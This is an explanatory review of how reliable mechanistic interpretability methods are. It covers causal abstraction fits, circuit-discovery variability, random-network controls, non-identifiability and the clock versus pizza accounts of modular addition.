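Some algorithms were harder to fit. One stores a copy of the first item and does everything else in a single step, and its IIA stayed at about 50% even in trained networks. A complex map fit it with more than 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but couldn't exceed 55% on 1.28 million. The lookup table in the proof was apparently too complicated for the map to learn at that scale.

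The team then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The chosen algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the team found near-perfect maps for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had near-perfect IIA from the start. When the map was a rotation, IIA rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

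The researchers chose the algorithm, and the fit to the untrained models came from training the map on a million swaps, with the algorithm's output as the correct answer for each. The models only had to produce different activations for different sentences and an output that changed with those activations. A pass under these conditions is therefore about equally likely whether or not a model uses the algorithm (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

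Testing the 410-million-parameter model on new names did separate the trained version from the untrained one. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. With new names, the team could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained version. For the trained version, the complex map still worked perfectly and the rotation worked reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model had probably depended on memorised names.

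However, testing on new inputs isn't always enough. In the task with two pairs, the items were random lists of numbers, so the test items were also new. The maps for untrained networks still scored above 80%.

### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This remedy assumes that the network stores each variable along its own direction or set of directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis.

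Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this remedy on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

is true, where P, Q and R each state that a particular pair of items matches. One algorithm works out the two brackets and combines them. Another works out "P or R" and combines it with Q. They always give the same answer, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. The team trained some networks to use one algorithm and some to use the other.

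| Algorithm the network learned | IIA of that algorithm, rotation | IIA of the other algorithm, rotation | Complex map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brackets | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| "P or R", then Q | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

The rotations identified the right algorithm, while the complex maps did not. But the training had forced each variable into a fixed set of neurons, which is the easiest case for a rotation. Networks that learn a task by themselves may store information differently. For example, other researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. A rotation could miss a variable stored this way, and a researcher might then reject the algorithm the network actually uses.

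The team calls this the non-linear representation dilemma and knows of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They recommend linear maps if there is good reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise a compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations.

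Some developers of causal abstraction accept the theorem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger and two colleagues agree that every network implements every algorithm if nothing constrains the translation. They connect the result to an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system could count as running any program. Philosophers had assumed that stricter causal conditions would avoid this problem.

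### False algorithms that fit linear maps

Linear maps can also fit false algorithms. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent language model follows, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

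The team tested Pythia-1B with a map that rotates the activation and then linearly transforms two of the resulting numbers. Swapping the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs much more likely, as the false rule predicts. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains a number g for gender, −1 for male and 1 for female, and a number n that makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now take the linear map

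φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

| | Activation (g, n) | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Man | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Woman | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Man, with the first number from woman | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Reversing the map after the swap gives n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb's number, but the map connects the two. A rotation could raise n only to 0, the borderline, and this illustrates why the more flexible map works better.

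Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions work similarly, by combining a disconnected part with a dormant one. But here the model may use both directions for other purposes, so neither has to look unusual. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can create one whenever the two groups of inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

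The team found a more plausible case in arithmetic than the gender rule, which nobody would seriously propose. A benchmark had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so moving the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

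The team then found reasons to doubt that the model uses this variable. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the direction that changed the answer was perpendicular to it. The gender rule had shown the same pattern. The two directions were aligned for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform.

Removing the two dimensions that the map had found also did little harm. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model may still use the dimensions that the map found, because other parts of the model can compensate for their loss.

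Another control, which is harder to explain away, showed that the same kind of map could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. A carry would never do this. The model may still store the carry in a non-linear form, so the experiment casts doubt on this variable but not on the whole algorithm.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

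*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, since many of its methods, including causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found an early example in image recognition in 2018, when they studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's prediction. The maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the model's weights, so a plausible map was not evidence of what the model had learned.

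Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that compare probes on a trained model with probes on 100 randomised versions of it.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Layers that beat simple guessing | Layers that beat the randomised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | all | none |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | all | middle layers only |
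| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M | all | clearest in the final layers |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result, but a probe's success is weak evidence that training produced such a representation. Like a sparse autoencoder on an untrained network, a probe can rely on the words themselves, learning that "terrible" indicates negative sentiment.

The geography experiment used a stricter control, which kept Pythia's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the token vectors alone. It explained about 38% after the last random layer, but slightly more with the trained layers than from the token vectors. The model's layers add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

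The paper proposes a general test for such comparisons. If a researcher repeats an analysis on B randomised models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a score this high if the real model were just another randomised one. With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so that many can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

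The paper calls beating a random network "a very low bar". Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained model, and each control tests a different alternative explanation. The paper recommends that researchers state which alternatives their evidence rules out and which remain.

The choice of control matters for causal abstraction too. Running the analysis on an untrained model reveals the problem with the complex maps for indirect object identification, but it might not reveal the problem with the gender rule, because that map uses a direction for verb number that Pythia learned in training. A better control for the gender rule is to fit the same kind of map to a deliberately false algorithm and see how well it scores.

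## Thousands of defensible analyses of one behaviour

Researchers can search for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards, instead of starting with an algorithm. The search involves many choices with no single right answer. If reasonable choices lead to different circuits, an analyst who expects a particular result may be able to find an analysis that supports it.

### How circuit discovery works

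Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, which is slow, so researchers have since automated the search. The software treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

To find out which edges matter, the analyst pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the relevant information, such as a sentence with three different names in the IOI task. Activation patching then replaces the signal along a single edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and the resulting change in the model's output is the exact effect of that edge.

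Measuring this for every edge and prompt takes too long in most models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates it with

score = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a

where a is the signal along the edge, M is an output quantity such as the logit difference, and ∂M/∂a is the gradient of M. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward calculation give the scores for all edges at once. A gradient at one point can be a poor guide to a large change, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

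The software then averages each edge's score over all the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that analysts usually keep the fewest edges that reach a chosen level of faithfulness, typically at least 80%. Another method, ACDC, tests edges one by one and removes those with little effect.

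### One task analysed 15,840 ways

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work. A circuit could serve as evidence of this only if a second analyst would report a compatible result.

Mahale applied combinations of seven analytic choices to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale set the plan before the main experiment. The software crashed on one of the seven options for scoring edges, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components take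 part.

| Layers credited | Few components | Moderate number | Many components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common claim is that many components in the early layers are responsible for the behaviour, and the second most common is that a few components in the late layers are. Mahale regards these claims as contradictory, and an analyst who expected either one could have found a defensible analysis to support it. But the program had to pick one group of layers, and the published circuit has duplicate-token heads in the first four layers and name movers in the last four, so both claims may be partly right.

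Mahale measures disagreement with the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses produce different claims. If N analyses produce several claims, and n_c of them produce claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

For example, if three analysts credit early layers and two credit late layers, six of the ten pairs of analysts disagree, so F is 0.6. Across the 7,561 analyses, the flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible claims, the highest possible rate was about 89%.

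Agreeing on one choice in advance would not solve the problem. The table shows the flip rate among analyses that share each choice.

| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate once fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to score edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold a circuit must meet | 3 | 70.7% |
| Method of corrupting prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
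| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

### The effect of circuit size

To compare the circuits themselves, Mahale used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two 200-edge circuits that share 15 edges have 385 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 15/385, or about 4%. The median overlap in Mahale's study was also about 4%.

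Much of the apparent disagreement in that median comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lay entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit would have an overlap of 0.1% with it. Mahale's counts imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not have exceeded 4%. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether the analyses found the same important edges.

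Circuit size also explains part of the conflict between early and late layers. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges produced the same claim, and the counts imply that it was the one about many components in early layers. These circuits make up two thirds of those that support that claim. Each contains nearly a third of the model's edges, so they are poor evidence that the behaviour happens in any particular part of the model.

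A fairer test compares circuits of the same size, and Mahale also did this for random sets of edges.

| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
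| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the flip rate at fixed size was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones, so the discovered circuits contain some information about the model. Random circuits look more stable at 500 to 2,000 edges, but only because a random set that large touches almost every component and so nearly always produces the same claim. The comparison is informative up to about 200 edges. In that range, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones at every size, but analysts would still disagree in a third to more than half of cases.

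The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

The overlap between circuits can also look higher than it is. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict steps in formal proofs. Circuits from two versions of a model seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule chose the top ten heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

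### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Better measurements might not make analysts agree, because several explanations can meet the same criteria perfectly. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with a network small enough to check every possible circuit.

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". They always give the same answer but calculate different intermediate values.

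The team first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then searched for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations.

Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. They tested only two algorithms, found both in the network, and counted 159 ways of matching them to neurons. In every one, swapping values between inputs had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted.

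These counts somewhat exaggerate the variety, since they treat two circuits that differ by a single connection as different. Even so, the standard criteria could not determine which algorithm the network used. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. However, the number fell when the team trained one network to compute up to four functions at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs a vast number of tasks, so results from tiny networks may not carry over directly.

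There is some evidence that one behaviour can have many valid circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a single task in a large language model can have several structurally distinct circuits, each faithful, sparse and complete. Its search method penalises overlap between circuits, which makes it more likely to find alternatives that an ordinary search would miss.

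Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is only to predict or control the network, but a mechanistic claim is meant to do more.

### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Some disagreement arises simply because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

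Averaging reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so a small change in the average can add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

The team tested how much this matters by repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and rerunning the whole search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The team tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%.

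Some of the circuits in the study were poor explanations. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples. Differences among such circuits are less worrying than differences among accurate ones. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because noise in the estimates could also cause instability.

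Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that better estimates can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Suppose the activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts, where the gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 10:

EAP-IG: 1 × (2 + 10)/2 = 6

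step by step: (1 × 2) + (0 × 10) = 2

The step-by-step calculation is more accurate because the activation was not changing when the gradient was high. The team's method, CEAP, uses this calculation. CEAP's circuits overlapped across different samples of prompts at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

### Variants of the same task

Other differences between circuits seem to come from the model. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that require a singular or plural verb, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A researcher who averaged over both groups would get one circuit for what may be two mechanisms.

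Rai and colleagues tested this possibility with 32 variants of four tasks, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The IOI variants, for example, had two or three people, active or passive sentences, and names or labels such as "Person X". Entity binding is the entity-tracking task about objects in boxes. The team found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They measured faithfulness as

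f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the average logit difference and "empty" means that every component receives its signal from the corrupted prompt. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
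| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 43 of 136 pairs (32%), each circuit worked on the other's variant. This rate understates how often circuits transferred, because a pair counted only if both transfers succeeded. Of the 272 individual transfers, 172 (63%) succeeded. A failure could be small, but some were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task.

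The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. If only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other mechanism plus extra parts.

The team searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using prompts that were half addition and half entity binding. A high faithfulness score would not reveal this mixture.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
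|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's own task. Yet it shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. Someone who guessed that the two tasks share one mechanism could cite the mixed circuit's scores as support, even though the specialised circuits fail on each other's task.

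The team suggests grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. This grouping separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, but in the other pairs it did not consistently reveal more structure than dividing the prompts at random.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that most of each circuit it examined also appeared in circuits for other tasks, and only a few important components were specific to one task. A circuit can therefore be necessary and sufficient for a task even if it consists mostly of components that the model also uses for other tasks.

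### Circuits that pruning creates

Some methods search directly for the smallest set of parts that performs a task. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero and pruned them to obtain small, readable circuits. A researcher who repeated the work on three simple tasks found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models, but that the circuits sometimes worked differently from the models they came from.

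One check used a nonsense rule, under which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size therefore gave some warning, though 30 nodes would have looked impressively small without that comparison.

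Even the circuit for the real task was misleading. One attention head attends strongly to the person's name in the full model, but spreads its attention evenly over the text in the pruned version. It still gets the right information there only because the remaining parts of the circuit respond almost exclusively to names.

Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The prompts used for pruning always named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender, which this shortcut could not explain. The researcher pruned the model 100 times with different random choices and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many used only the shortcut and failed when the genders matched.

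Pruning can produce such circuits because it selects which parts to remove, and removing the right combination can create a route to the answer that the full model does not use. A normalisation step in the model also magnifies small contributions once pruning has removed most of the others. Preventing this made the circuits larger but did not always make them behave more like the model. Attribution methods do not optimise the final answer in the same way, so they may be less likely to produce such circuits.

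### Different circuits with the same function

Different-looking circuits may carry out the same computation, which is the most direct reply to the sceptical findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model must complete a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They sorted words into four groups by how common they were in the training data, added a mixed group, and used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

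Circuits found for rare and common words differed, as did circuits from repeated searches on words of similar frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 37% between frequency groups and 39% within a group. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The team then added the edges found in only one group's circuits to the edges shared by all groups. If those extra edges handled rare words, for instance, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Instead, the average improvement on other groups was 81–97% as large as on the group the edges came from.

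One result seemed to suggest the opposite. In Pythia-1.4B, rare-word circuits scored 92% on common words, while common-word circuits scored 72% on rare words. The team attributes this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. The gap did not generally appear in a second task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

The tests would probably have detected any substantial separate mechanisms. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the tests detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed very small effects, or specialisation within a single component.

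The team also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. It keeps every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A researcher using this test could credit a circuit with accuracy that depends on edges outside it.

Mahale disputes that this reply applies to the IOI study. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should have answered the same examples correctly. They agreed on 60% of examples, but given their overall accuracy, almost all of that agreement could have been chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

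This evidence is inconclusive. At the smallest size, the circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names, so their disagreements may reflect failure at the task rather than different mechanisms. At the largest size, they were right about 95% of the time, and kappa depended on a small number of errors. The studies also differed in design, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the main method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale mostly changed the method.

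Even if different circuits perform the same computation, that would support only claims about what the model computes. A claim that particular edges or layers are responsible would still depend on which circuit the search happened to return.

### Certified circuits

Another response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that a discovery method still finds when the data changes. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They include a component if the method selects it in a large enough share of the runs, exclude it if the method rejects it just as consistently, and otherwise label it undecided and leave it out of the final circuit.

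This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the probability of deleting each example from a subset. If someone changes r of the original examples, a subset is unaffected whenever it happens to omit all r of them, which has probability pʳ. The share of runs that select a component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

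τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers one changed example. With p = 0.99 it covers 59, but the discovery method uses only about 1% of the data in each run, so this works only with a large set of examples.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG needed 30% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy of 100%, while the certified version needed 12.9%. On the greater-than task, the figures were 4% and 1%. Anani and colleagues also found improvements on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that the unstable components were often specific to the examples.

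However, the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. In Mahale's study, the sample of prompts was the least influential of the seven choices, and holding it fixed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A certified circuit could still change if the analyst chose another metric, ablation method or objective. A stable result can also be consistently wrong, since a method that always returned the textbook circuit without examining the model would pass the certification test.

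## Training the same model again from another seed

Certification protects a circuit against changes in the examples, but training could also have produced a different model. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines these and other random choices. Training with another seed produces a model with different weights that usually behaves much like the original. Whether this second model can refute a mechanistic claim depends on how general the claim is.

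| What the claim is about | Example | If the second model works differently | If it works the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model | Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies names | The claim may still be true | Slight support at most |
| Every model trained this way | GPT-2 small would develop name movers from any seed | The claim is false | Some support, which grows with more seeds |
| Transformers in general | Any transformer that learns the IOI task develops name movers | The claim is false | Weak support, because the design and data have not changed |

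*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that researchers usually want general conclusions but can study only particular models, and that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. A default hypothesis applies a general claim to a model nobody has examined yet, so retraining with another seed also shows how far such guesses can be trusted.

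### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 11 + 2 = 1. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers trained on this task and described a method that others later named the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that similar networks can use a different method, the pizza algorithm.

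Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. If angles run clockwise from 12, then 11 is at 330° and 2 is at 60°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the two numbers. For 11 and 2, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, though some are on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

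| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | 195°, on the same line | 0.71 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 420°, or 60° | none | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza algorithm. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, but their answer is different. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs were still difficult. Their pizza network reduced this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

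This weakness also provides a test. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on an ordinary clock. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a pizza network should be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

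Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer that learned where to attend with one that always attended equally to both numbers. Only the second showed the predicted loss of confidence. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a researcher who expected a clock and tested nothing else could have reported fairly good support for the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap on artificial data, where a set of patterns based on either algorithm explained 81% of the variation produced by the other.

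A pizza network refutes the claim that every network trained on modular addition uses a clock, but not the narrower claim that Nanda and colleagues' networks did. Zhong and colleagues could switch between the two algorithms by adjusting how much the network relied on learned attention, so the seed was not the main reason for the difference. Wider networks had to rely more on learned attention before they switched to the clock.

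Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles by the team's strict definition. For those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%.

### A common description

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than this suggests. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both algorithms as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

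Each neuron in the networks responds to a group of answers close together on one of the circles. Neurons that use other circles respond to other groups, and the correct answer is the one the groups share. McCracken and colleagues tested this account on networks with one to four layers. In many settings, they could replace the neurons' responses with simple waves and keep the network's accuracy at 100%.

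The shared description supports the idea that different networks learn something similar, but not the original claim that they add angles. McCracken and colleagues call it a template and accept that clock and pizza circuits could implement it in very different ways. A template rules out less than a specific algorithm does, so it is less surprising when many networks fit it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and doubt that the clock algorithm occurs at all. They took the clock and pizza networks released by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to groups of neurons that used the same circle. If the networks had added angles, every point would have been on the rim of a circle. In both networks, the points instead filled a disc, as they do when a network adds or averages two positions, and two dimensions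 captured more than 99% of the variation.

If the re-examination of this network is right, the clock explanation is wrong even for a standard example of a clock network. Training the model again from another seed could not have shown this, because the claim was about the existing network.

This is not settled, however. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the neurons' inputs, while Zhong and colleagues' confidence test is based on the final answers, which do differ between the two networks. By that test, every network in *Grokking Can Be Steered* counts as a clock, whatever its seed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still treats the clock and the pizza as different mechanisms.

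Some differences between seeds are less disputed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that several frequencies, each corresponding to a different circle, compete within every neuron during training. The random starting weights may therefore influence which circles a network ends up with, even if all the networks use their circles in the same way.

None of this research can establish how transformers in general add. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model uses the same base-10 mechanism as for ordinary sums, in a circuit of just 28 neurons in layer 18. Someone who knew about the small networks might instead have guessed that it places the 12 months on a circle.

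### Attention heads across seeds

For language models, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott suggests comparing components by what they do, when they form during training, where they are in the model, how they interact with other components and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy.

Trott applied part of this scheme to previous-token heads, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a head h and a text of n tokens, the score was the average share of attention that went to the token just before:

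R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A_h(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from token i to token j.

| Property | Result across seeds |
|---|---|
| Function | Not tested, because Trott measured attention but not its effect on the model's predictions |
| Timing | Very similar, with attention to the previous token rising after about 1,000 training steps |
| Layer | Less consistent: in the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others |
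| Number within the layer | No reason to expect agreement, because the numbering is arbitrary |

The similarity in timing partly reflects how Trott measured it. Training curves from two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from different sizes averaged 0.95. But any two curves that rise once and then level off will be strongly correlated, even if one rises somewhat later. The starting point of the rise, typically between steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step run, is more informative. Larger models tended to start slightly earlier and reach a higher peak.

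Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, conclude from such findings that a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description. They want researchers to describe mechanisms in terms that hold across training runs. They cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which the overall mechanisms were consistent but the neurons involved kept changing. This is good advice for general claims, but someone repairing or monitoring a particular model still needs to know which components to examine, so the neuron's number is useful to them.

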